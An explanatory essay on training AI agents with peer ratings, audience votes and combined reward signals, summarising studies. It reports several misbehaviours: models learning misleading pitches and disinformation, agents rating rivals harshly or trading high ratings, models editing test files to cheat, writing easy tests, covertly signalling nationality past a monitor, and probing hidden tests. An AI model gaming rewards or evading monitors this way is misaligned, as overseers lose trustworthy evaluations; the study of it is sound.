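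The paper's summary makes the effect look larger and tidier than the table does. It correctly reports a 188.6% rise in Qwen's false social-media posts, but that is about three more posts in every hundred. For elections, it sets a 4.9% vote gain beside a 22.3% rise in disinformation, though the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen. The rise in misleading sales pitches is about four pitches per model out of 1,024, which could be chance. The strongest evidence is Qwen's social-media result and the fact that nine of the ten combinations of model and harmful behaviour got worse. The exception was Llama's false social-media posts, which became less common.

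Misleading claims also can't account for most of the extra votes. Only 2.6% of Llama's sales pitches were misleading after training. Even if those pitches had won every vote, they would have added only 1.3 points to the win rate, which rose by 5.9. The rest of the gain must have come from pitches that GPT-4o considered accurate. This suggests that the firm could throw out misleading winners before training and keep most of the gain. However, in the booking experiment of Williams and colleagues, a similar filter only changed the form of the manipulation.

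The experiment shows what training on an audience's votes can do, but it doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because both messages in training came from the same model. Real competition adds further pressure to exaggerate. Suppose a seller that exaggerates wins 56% of customers against an honest rival. If both exaggerate, each gets 50% and customers are worse informed, but a seller that stops alone falls to 44%. El and Zou call this a race to the bottom.

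Simulated audiences can compare thousands of messages cheaply, and in one case their preferences closely matched people's. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), compared with 55.9% in the simulation. The simulated votes and social media responses weren't checked against people. The human participants also said only which description would make them more likely to buy. Neither they nor the simulated customers ever received a watch case that wasn't silicone, returned it or warned others, so the results can't show whether misleading pitches would keep winning sales in a real market. And since one model played all 20 audience members, a single weakness could sway the whole audience, whereas real people's weaknesses vary more.

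### Agents as one another's raters

Agents can rate one another without an outside audience. In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), 12 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each wrote 35 questions, answered all 420, and graded every other model's answers from 1 to 10. This produced 55,440 ratings, excluding the grades that models gave themselves.

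The researchers tested whether the ratings reflected accuracy by having the models grade answers to two existing sets of questions with known answers. A model's average rating from its peers correlated with its accuracy at 0.904 on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and at 0.873 on GSM8K. Self-ratings correlated with accuracy at only 0.538 on TruthfulQA. These figures are imprecise because they come from just 12 models, and the first correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.69 to 0.97.

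The peers were worse at grading individual answers. One of the researchers graded 540 answers to the models' own questions, and these grades correlated with the peers' average at 0.52. Disagreement among the peers explains little of the gap, because two peers' grades correlated at 0.609 on average, which gives the mean of 11 peers a consistency reliability of about 0.94. The peers may have made the same errors, the one human grader may have made errors too, and most answers were good, which leaves less variation to detect. An agent in training learns from the grades of individual answers, so 0.52 is more relevant to training than 0.904.

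Margalit and colleagues repeated the grading with the models' names visible, and again with the names hidden but the answers in a fixed order. Visible names raised some models' scores and lowered others'. In the fixed order, the model whose answer came first scored 0.39 points higher than it did when the order was random. Each model always had the same position, however, so part of the difference may be specific to that model. Some raters were much stricter than others, but correcting for this hardly changed the ranking, because almost every rater graded almost every model.

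Leaving out self-ratings doesn't stop an agent from raising its own rank, because it can still lower its rivals' scores by rating them strictly. If one of the 12 models grades everyone 2 points too low, each of its rivals loses 2/11 = 0.18 points and its own score doesn't change. Higher-ranked models tended to be stricter raters (a correlation of −0.685), and this effect may account for a small part of that.

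Nobody was training these models to win, but agents trained for rank could learn to give their rivals low ratings. Margalit and colleagues suggest partitioning the raters, a remedy from research on peer selection. The firm could split its variants into two groups of ten, have each group rate only the other, and keep the best two from each. An agent would then never rate its competitors, but the firm would lose one of the three best agents if all three were in the same group.

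### Training on peers' scores

Hernandez, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Vision and Language Models*, trained three models on one another's ratings. The models answer questions about images, and the method, Panel of Peers, repeats four steps:

1. Each model writes 15 answers to a question whose correct answer it never sees.
2. All three models grade each of the 45 answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, verbosity, coherence and complexity. The program adds the five grades, divides by 25 and averages over the raters.
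3. If the best answer scores at least 0.85, the program pairs it with the worst.
4. Each model trains to prefer the better answer of each pair.

On 15 benchmarks with known answers, used as an outside check, the models' average score rose from about 48% to 57% over three rounds, with gains of roughly 6, 2 and 1 points. Some of the largest gains came on benchmarks whose training questions the models had already seen, such as ScienceQA, where one model went from 66.8% to 86.4%. Still, a version of that model trained on the dataset's reference answers to the same questions averaged 54.0%, about 3 points less than the version trained with peer ratings. The peers' long, varied answers may simply have been better training material than the reference answers, which were short and sometimes wrong.

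In *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the peers are three roles played by one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. A Proposer writes a question, a Solver answers it several times, and a Judge grades both the question and the answers. The Proposer's reward $R_P$ is

$$R_P = \frac{q + (1 - \bar v) + f}{3}$$

where $q$ is the Judge's grade for the question, $\bar v$ is its average grade for the Solver's answers, and $f$ is 1 if the output has the right format. All three lie between 0 and 1. A clear question ($q$ = 0.9) on which the Solver averages 0.4 earns (0.9 + 0.6 + 1)/3 = 0.83. Half of the Solver's reward comes from the Judge's grade and half from format. The Judge earns a reward only for format, so nothing in the training rewards it for being right.

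Chen and colleagues tested the model on 22 benchmarks with known answers, where its average rose from 55.33 to 59.87. The filter on questions mattered most, as the average reached only 56.15 without it. A Proposer can earn the difficulty reward with a question that nobody could answer, so the system keeps only questions that the Judge grades at 0.7 or above. But the filter depends on the Judge's grades, and the Judge is likely to make the same mistakes as the Solver because they are the same network.

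The Red Queen Gödel Machine (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem directly. It is named after the hypothesis in biology that each species must keep evolving because its competitors do. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, it evolves self-modifying agents, but it also evolves their evaluators. It divides the search into periods, and within each period a single frozen evaluator grades all the work. During that period, the system tests rival evaluators on examples with trusted labels, such as real decisions to accept or reject a paper. A rival replaces the frozen evaluator at the end of the period only if it did better on this test. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, so that it never compares a lenient evaluator's grades with a strict one's.

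On DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, the system used an evolving code reviewer alongside the tests. The best coding agent it found passed 82.1% of the tasks held back for testing, compared with 75.0% for a search without the evolving reviewer. These percentages fit a set of 28 or 56 tasks, so the lead may be only two or four tasks.

No program can check a research paper, and Iacob and colleagues used panels of AI judges to assess the papers and mathematical proofs that their agents wrote. Each panel included a judge that the system itself had evolved. Removing that judge gives a fairer test:

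| Work and judges | Hand-built agent | Search with a fixed evaluator | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted, all four judges | – | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Papers accepted, without its own judge | – | 25.7% | 43.7% |
| Proof score out of 7, all three judges | 4.07 | 3.73 | 4.33 |
| Proof score out of 7, without its own judge | 4.08 | 3.60 | 4.03 |

The lead in papers remains after the removal, but the lead over the hand-built prover disappears. The winning paper writer also came from a search about five times as long as its rival's, though a writer from a search of similar size to the rival's still had 38.8% of its papers accepted. The four AI judges accepted between 5% and 86% of the best writer's papers. No person read them, so the result shows that the writer learned to satisfy several AI reviewers but doesn't show whether it writes better science.

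### When peer scores drift together

If all raters become more generous by the same amount, a population's ranking doesn't change, but answers that used to fail a fixed threshold can now pass it. In Panel of Peers, for example, an answer rated 4 out of 5 on all five qualities scores 0.80 and fails the 0.85 threshold. If each rater gives it one more point on two of those qualities, the same answer scores 0.88 and enters the training data.

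Whether scores drift up or down depends on how the agents are rewarded. Agents rewarded for their rank gain by marking others down, while agents rewarded for their average score gain nothing directly from rating others generously. They can still gain if they recognise their peers and exchange high ratings with them. Hiding names makes such exchanges harder, though agents may still recognise one another's style. In Multi-Agent Evolve, the same network gives the grade and benefits from it, so no exchange is needed.

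Copying peers can also reduce the variety of what a population tries, even when the agents judge their peers' choices correctly. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026), ten agents chose repeatedly among 25 options with unknown payoffs. When agents running GPT-OSS-20B could see a peer's last choice and its payoff, the option they copied was better than any they had found themselves in 93.2% of comparable cases. Yet the population tried far fewer options and earned 20.7% less than agents working alone. In a second experiment, the agents wrote and copied instructions for solving tasks, and by the end most of the instructions came from one or two early discoveries.

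Language models also settle on peers too quickly. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model assign each of 50 tasks to one of two peers, one right 60% of the time and the other 50%. Even GPT-5 often settled on one peer within the first few rounds, sometimes the worse one. The firm should therefore use a rule to decide which agents rate or teach which others, and give little-tested agents a fair number of trials.

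Tasks can drift as well as scores. The 12 models in *Agents-as-Peers* wrote 420 questions, only 346 of them distinct, and six models independently produced the same old puzzle about machines making widgets. When a population writes its own tests, much of its work can go to familiar problems.

Peer scores stay reliable when the firm mixes in unmarked work whose quality it knows from another source. That work has to resemble what the agents currently produce. One evolved reviewer that Iacob and colleagues tested was accurate on human-written papers but accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. They then rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at about the same rate, roughly 30%, but lost some accuracy on the human papers. It may also have learned to reject good AI papers, since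 nobody had checked which of the accepted ones deserved acceptance. For its coding agents, the firm would do better to have maintainers grade a fresh sample of the agents' own patches in every round, and to test the peer raters on those patches.

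## How can ratings and performance measures be combined?

Employers combined measured results with judgements long before AI developers did. Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, paid its workers piece rates for measured output, but about half of a typical worker's pay was a bonus based on managers' views of the worker's cooperation, innovation and dependability. Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profit on repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary ones, and Sears dropped the scheme in 1992.

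Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, worked out when a firm should use both kinds of measure. In the model, which their 1993 working paper sets out in detail, effort raises both an employee's real contribution and a measured result, but not always by the same amount. Let $\mu$ be the effect on the measured result divided by the effect on the contribution, with an average of 1. If the firm pays only for measured results, the best bonus, as a share of the contribution's full value, is

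$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + \operatorname{var}(\mu)}$$

A perfect measure has a variance of 0, and the firm should pay the full value. If the variance is 1, the firm should pay half, because a large bonus makes people work hardest when the measured result is easy to raise, whether or not the firm benefits.

A bonus based on judgement can reward what an objective measure leaves out, but no court can enforce it, so employees have to trust the firm to pay. Baker and colleagues show that in some circumstances neither this kind of bonus nor pay based on the objective measure is profitable alone, but a suitable combination is. But if the objective measure is good enough, the firm can't sustain a bonus based on judgement, because it would lose too little by breaking its promise and relying on the objective measure.

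Training an agent involves no such promise, so the results about trust don't apply, but the advice to weaken incentives based on a distorted measure still does. Halving the reward has no effect in GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The firm would instead have to train for fewer steps or give more weight to another signal.

### A weighted sum

The simplest way to use two signals is to add them. Suppose a rating and a test score both measure a patch's quality on the same scale, with independent errors of variance 1 for the rating and 0.5 for the test score. If the rating has weight $w$ and the test score has the rest, the sum has an error variance of

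$$V = w^2 \times 1 + (1-w)^2 \times 0.5$$

The slope of $V$ is $2w - (1-w)$, which is zero at $w = 1/3$. The best weights are therefore 1/3 for the rating and 2/3 for the test score, and the error variance is 1/9 + 2/9 = 1/3, lower than for either signal alone. In general, each weight should be in inverse proportion to the signal's error variance:

$$w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}, \qquad V = \frac{1}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

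These weights are wrong if the errors are correlated, which is likely when reviewers rely on the same few simple checks as the tests.

| Correlation of errors | Error variance with weights 1/3 and 2/3 | Best weight for the rating | Error variance with the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | −0.18 | 0.49 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the original weights do worse than the test score alone. The best weight for the rating is then negative, because the rating mainly helps to estimate the error that both signals share. A negative weight may be statistically sound, but it would work badly in a reward because an agent could get a higher reward by writing patches that reviewers dislike.

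The derivation also assumes that both signals measure the same thing. If the tests measure whether a patch works and the reviewer judges whether it is easy to maintain, the error variances can't determine the weights, because the firm has to decide how much it values each quality. A weighted sum also lets a high score on one quality offset a low score on the other. If both signals are scaled from 0 to 1, with a weight of 1/3 on the reviewer's grade and 2/3 on the tests, a patch that gets the top grade but passes no tests scores the same as one that gets the lowest grade but passes half of them.

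*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) adds two checks to a reward model based on human preferences. One check compares the factual claims in two responses. The other writes and runs short programs to test whether a response follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit. A language model decides which checks each request needs. Peng and colleagues gave the preference score and each check a weight of 1 and did not derive the weights from the signals' errors.

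Across three benchmarks of paired responses, the reward model alone picked the better response 56.5% of the time. Combining it with the factual and instruction checks raised accuracy to 72.5%. When a language model scored the responses directly in place of the two checks, accuracy was only about 58%, so almost all of the gain came from how the checks worked and very little from adding another model's judgment. Only the instruction check is a measurement, because the factual check relied on what the language model already knew. Letting the language model search the web for the factual check lowered overall accuracy to 70.3%.

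Peng and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on rankings of its own responses. Ranking by the reward model alone lowered the trained model's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, from 54.8% to 51.6%, while ranking by a version of the combination raised it slightly to 55.3%. The combination also did better on instruction-following tests. Its advantage was smaller when the training responses came from other models, and on some benchmarks the reward model alone did better.

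Developers can also use the two signals on different tasks instead of adding them together. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes researchers who used checkable rewards for questions with definite answers and criteria scored by a judge for open-ended ones. The mixture worked better than either signal alone.

### A gate

A gate prevents good style from making up for broken code, because ratings count only for work that passes a check:

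$$R = \text{pass} \times \text{rating}$$

where "pass" is 1 or 0 and the rating lies between 0 and 1. The firm runs the tests first, gives 0 to every patch that fails, and sends only the others to the reviewer, which also saves the reviewer's time.

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) built a gate that uses human demonstrations instead of ratings. A second model, called a discriminator, learns to tell the demonstrations from the agent's work. An output that passes the check receives as its reward the discriminator's estimate of the probability that it is a demonstration. The discriminator keeps learning as the agent changes, so a habit that becomes more common in the agent's work than in the demonstrations soon lowers the reward.

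Damani and colleagues tested the method on fixing bugs in short Python programs. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about the same as with tests alone. But the model trained on tests alone rewrote whole programs, despite instructions not to, while the gated model made small edits like those of human programmers. Training on the discriminator alone produced small edits but no gain in accuracy. Small edits are easier to review, but they measured only correctness and the size of the edit, so the experiment doesn't show that maintainers would accept more of the patches.

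Another experiment used a deliberately flawed check. The model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, but it could also edit the file that tested its answer. Models trained on the test result alone cheated in over 96% of attempts, even with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the gate, cheating fell to 1% and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. The demonstrations came from the AI model o4-mini, and 10% of them contained cheating. The gate helped because the other 90% did not, so the discriminator could recognise cheating once it became common.

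Adding the two scores worked much less well than multiplying them on this task. Suppose the discriminator gives honest work 0.5 and obvious cheating 0. With a sum, a cheat gets 1 + 0 = 1 and an honest failure gets 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, so cheating gets a higher reward than trying and failing. With a product, both get 0, and only an honest success gets any reward. On the bug-fixing task, sums and products gave similar results.

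Damani and colleagues argue that the product puts correctness first. This is true of single outputs, since any pass earns more than any failure, but not of an agent's average reward. That average is the agent's pass rate times the average rating of its passing work, so an agent that passes 50% of the time with an average rating of 0.9 earns more (0.45) than one that passes 80% of the time with an average rating of 0.5 (0.40). The firm could instead reward each passing patch with 0.5 plus half its rating, and the two agents would then earn 0.475 and 0.60. But the firm would again have to choose a weight, which the plain product doesn't require.

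A gate also makes faulty tests more harmful, because an excellent patch that wrongly fails one gets 0 however highly the reviewer would have rated it. If the firm requires patches to pass all 40 tests, variants A and B both get 0, and a group of eight patches that all get 0 gives GRPO no training signal. The firm could begin with a lower pass mark and raise it as the agents improve.

Some gates depend on judgement. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the AI developer StepFun's report on its model of that name, describes a reward model that scores open-ended responses. Responses with fabricated citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language receive a reward of 0, whatever they scored. Deciding whether a claim is overconfident takes judgement, unlike checking whether a citation exists, so the overconfidence check has the weaknesses of a rating.

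### A rubric

A rubric divides quality into items, so the firm can check some by program and leave others to a reviewer or a judge model. If item $j$ has weight $w_j$ and a verdict $c_j$ of 1 (met) or 0 (not met), the reward for $k$ items is

$$R = \frac{w_1c_1 + \dots + w_kc_k}{w_1 + \dots + w_k}$$

Suppose the firm uses four items:

| Item | Checked by | Weight | Variant A | Variant B | Empty patch |
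|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the reported bug | Program | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Breaks no working feature | Program | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Repeats no code needlessly | Judge | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains the change | Judge | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward | | | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The empty patch earns more than half marks because it breaks nothing and repeats nothing. The firm could prevent this by awarding marks for the other items only if the patch passes the first.

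The weights in the table come from *Rubrics as Rewards*, in which Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. An AI model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 rubric items for each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged the responses. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, models trained this way scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on the judge's plain grades from 1 to 10. The gain on multiple-choice science questions was up to 7%.

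A further experiment shows where the gain on HealthBench came from:

| Training reward | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Plain grade | 23.9% |
| Grade by a judge that sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer accounts for 7.8 points of the 12-point gap between the plain grade and the best rubric. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, which may favour models trained on them. The gain on multiple-choice questions is smaller, but it is more independent evidence.

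Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when the judge read all the items and gave a single grade, instead of using the weighted formula. They called fixed weights potentially "brittle", and a generic list of items for every question did worse than items written for each one. Because a judge model assessed every item, the experiment supports more structured ratings but doesn't test combining ratings with measurements.

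For coding agents, rubrics written with access to the repository, as in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, can cover changes that no test checks. Two 2026 studies of agents that use other software suggest that the rubric items need to be specific.

In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), two investment bankers independently checked 2,464 items on spreadsheets, presentations and other work by AI agents. They agreed on 92.1% of the items, with a kappa of 0.82. This agreement is far higher than most of the figures for general qualities such as readability or relevance. Many items were narrow, such as whether a calculated figure was right or a number matched its source.

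*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang et al., 2026) uses broader criteria to judge how an agent should repair harm it has caused, for instance by installing malicious software. The eight criteria, which include speed, thoroughness and side effects, come from people's explanations of their choices between recovery plans. When two people judged the same pairs of plans, their agreement was only slightly better than chance (kappa = 0.15). The importance of each criterion also changed with the situation. For example, good communication mattered more in cases about mental health support than in cases about social media.

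Li and colleagues then used the rubric and, separately, a reward model trained on people's judgements to choose among an agent's candidate plans. The reward model beat the rubric by 45 Elo points, which means people would prefer its plans about 56% of the time. The rubric still beat the agent's ordinary behaviour by 75 points. A fixed list of broad criteria can therefore help, but a model that learns how the importance of each criterion varies can do better.

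Adding more verdict levels to a rubric doesn't necessarily make it more informative. StepFun's judge for agents that write research reports could mark a rubric item as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. StepFun found that the middle verdict often disagreed with experts' preferences, so it converted the three verdicts into two for training.

### An audit

In an audit, a cheap signal scores all the work and people rate a random sample to estimate its error. If $\bar J$ is the judge model's average grade for all of a variant's patches, and $\bar h_s$ and $\bar J_s$ are the reviewers' and the judge's averages on the sample, the corrected average is

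$$\bar J + (\bar h_s - \bar J_s)$$

Suppose the judge gives variant A's patches an average of 4.0 and variant B's 3.6. Reviewers grade 50 patches from each, and their grades average 0.9 points below the judge's for A and 0.1 below for B. The corrected averages are 3.1 for A and 3.5 for B, so B is better.

The judge reduces the number of human grades needed because the differences between its grades and the reviewers' usually vary less than the reviewers' grades do. If the reviewers' grades have a variance of 1 and the differences a variance of 0.5, 50 audited patches give about as precise an estimate as 100 human grades without the judge. According to the proof that Kohli cites, a judge no more capable than the agents can reduce the number of human grades needed by at most half.

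The firm needs a sample from each variant, since subtracting the same amount from all twenty would leave their ranking unchanged. With five audited patches per variant, the gap between two corrected averages would have a standard error of about 0.45 points, too large for the firm to detect most differences. With 50 it would be about 0.14, but the firm would need 1,000 human grades. It can audit some patches at a higher rate, such as those with the highest scores, if it weights each audited patch by the inverse of its chance of selection.

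Correcting the averages helps the firm select agents but doesn't help it train them. If the firm subtracts 0.9 from all of A's scores, every advantage in GRPO stays the same, and A keeps learning whatever the judge wrongly rewards. To change what A learns, the firm has to use the audited patches to retrain the judge or identify the kinds of patch it overrates. Even then, the audit can't correct errors that the reviewers share with the judge.

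Dücker and colleagues tested automatic verifiers against the bankers' verdicts, after a senior reviewer had settled disagreements. The agents had met 66.3% of the items, so a verifier that passed every item would have been 66.3% accurate. The researchers therefore measured how well each verifier identified unmet items. Their own verifier, which opens the agent's files and runs checks on them, had an F1 score of 0.864. The best of the other verifiers scored 0.852 and cost five times as much.

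When Dücker and colleagues tested verifiers on banking and personal-productivity tasks, one of the rival verifiers came close to the top in banking but fell behind in productivity, and another did the reverse. An audit on one kind of work is therefore a poor guide to a verifier's accuracy on another. The study also didn't train agents on the verifiers' scores, and Plesner and colleagues' experiments with cheap verifiers showed that accuracy doesn't reliably predict how well a verifier trains agents.

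### Rewarding a forecast instead of the outcome

Even a careful combination of signals can fail if an early action makes later work easier to pass. An agent that writes its own tests, for example, can write easy ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, deal with this by rewarding each step for its expected usefulness and withholding the later outcome. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA maximise different quantities at step $t$:

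$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + f_t$$

where $r_t$ is the immediate reward and $f_t$ is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. As with TAMER, the agent takes the future into account only through the overseer's judgement.

Suppose an agent writes tests and then a program, and the overseer gives both thorough and easy tests 0.8 because both are correct. The program then passes 60% of the thorough tests or 100% of the easy ones. Ordinary training with no discount adds the two rewards, for a total of 1.4 with thorough tests and 1.8 with easy ones, so the agent learns to write easy tests. Under MONA, the first step earns 0.8 either way, so the agent has no incentive to make its tests easier or harder, and its earlier habits still influence which kind it writes.

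Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ordinary training led to high rewards, but the resulting programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. MONA led to lower rewards but better programs, even though both methods used the same feedback.

In a second experiment, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then made decisions from its summaries. The researchers built the data so that knowing the applicant's nationality would improve the score. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, and a monitor did not catch this. With MONA, its decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as a model could without that information.

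MONA can prevent such plans even when the overseer can't recognise them, but it doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as flattering the overseer or writing a program that returns the expected outputs of the tests. The forecast must also be independent of what actually happens. When Farquhar and colleagues based the forecast on decisions by a fixed copy of the loan model, the agent learned to pass hints about nationality to the copy.

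The drawback is that the agent won't learn good plans whose value the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have forecast a low value for it. Poor forecasts can also hurt ordinary performance. In a simple simulation of pushing boxes, noisy forecasts made short-sighted agents less reliable, though letting them look a few steps ahead restored good performance without leading them to cheat.

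In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for existing systems and recommended better monitoring first. METR has since caught GPT-5.6 Sol using intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests, the kind of multi-step plan MONA is meant to discourage. The firm could try MONA where its agents can influence their own evaluation, such as when they write tests, and keep outcome rewards elsewhere.
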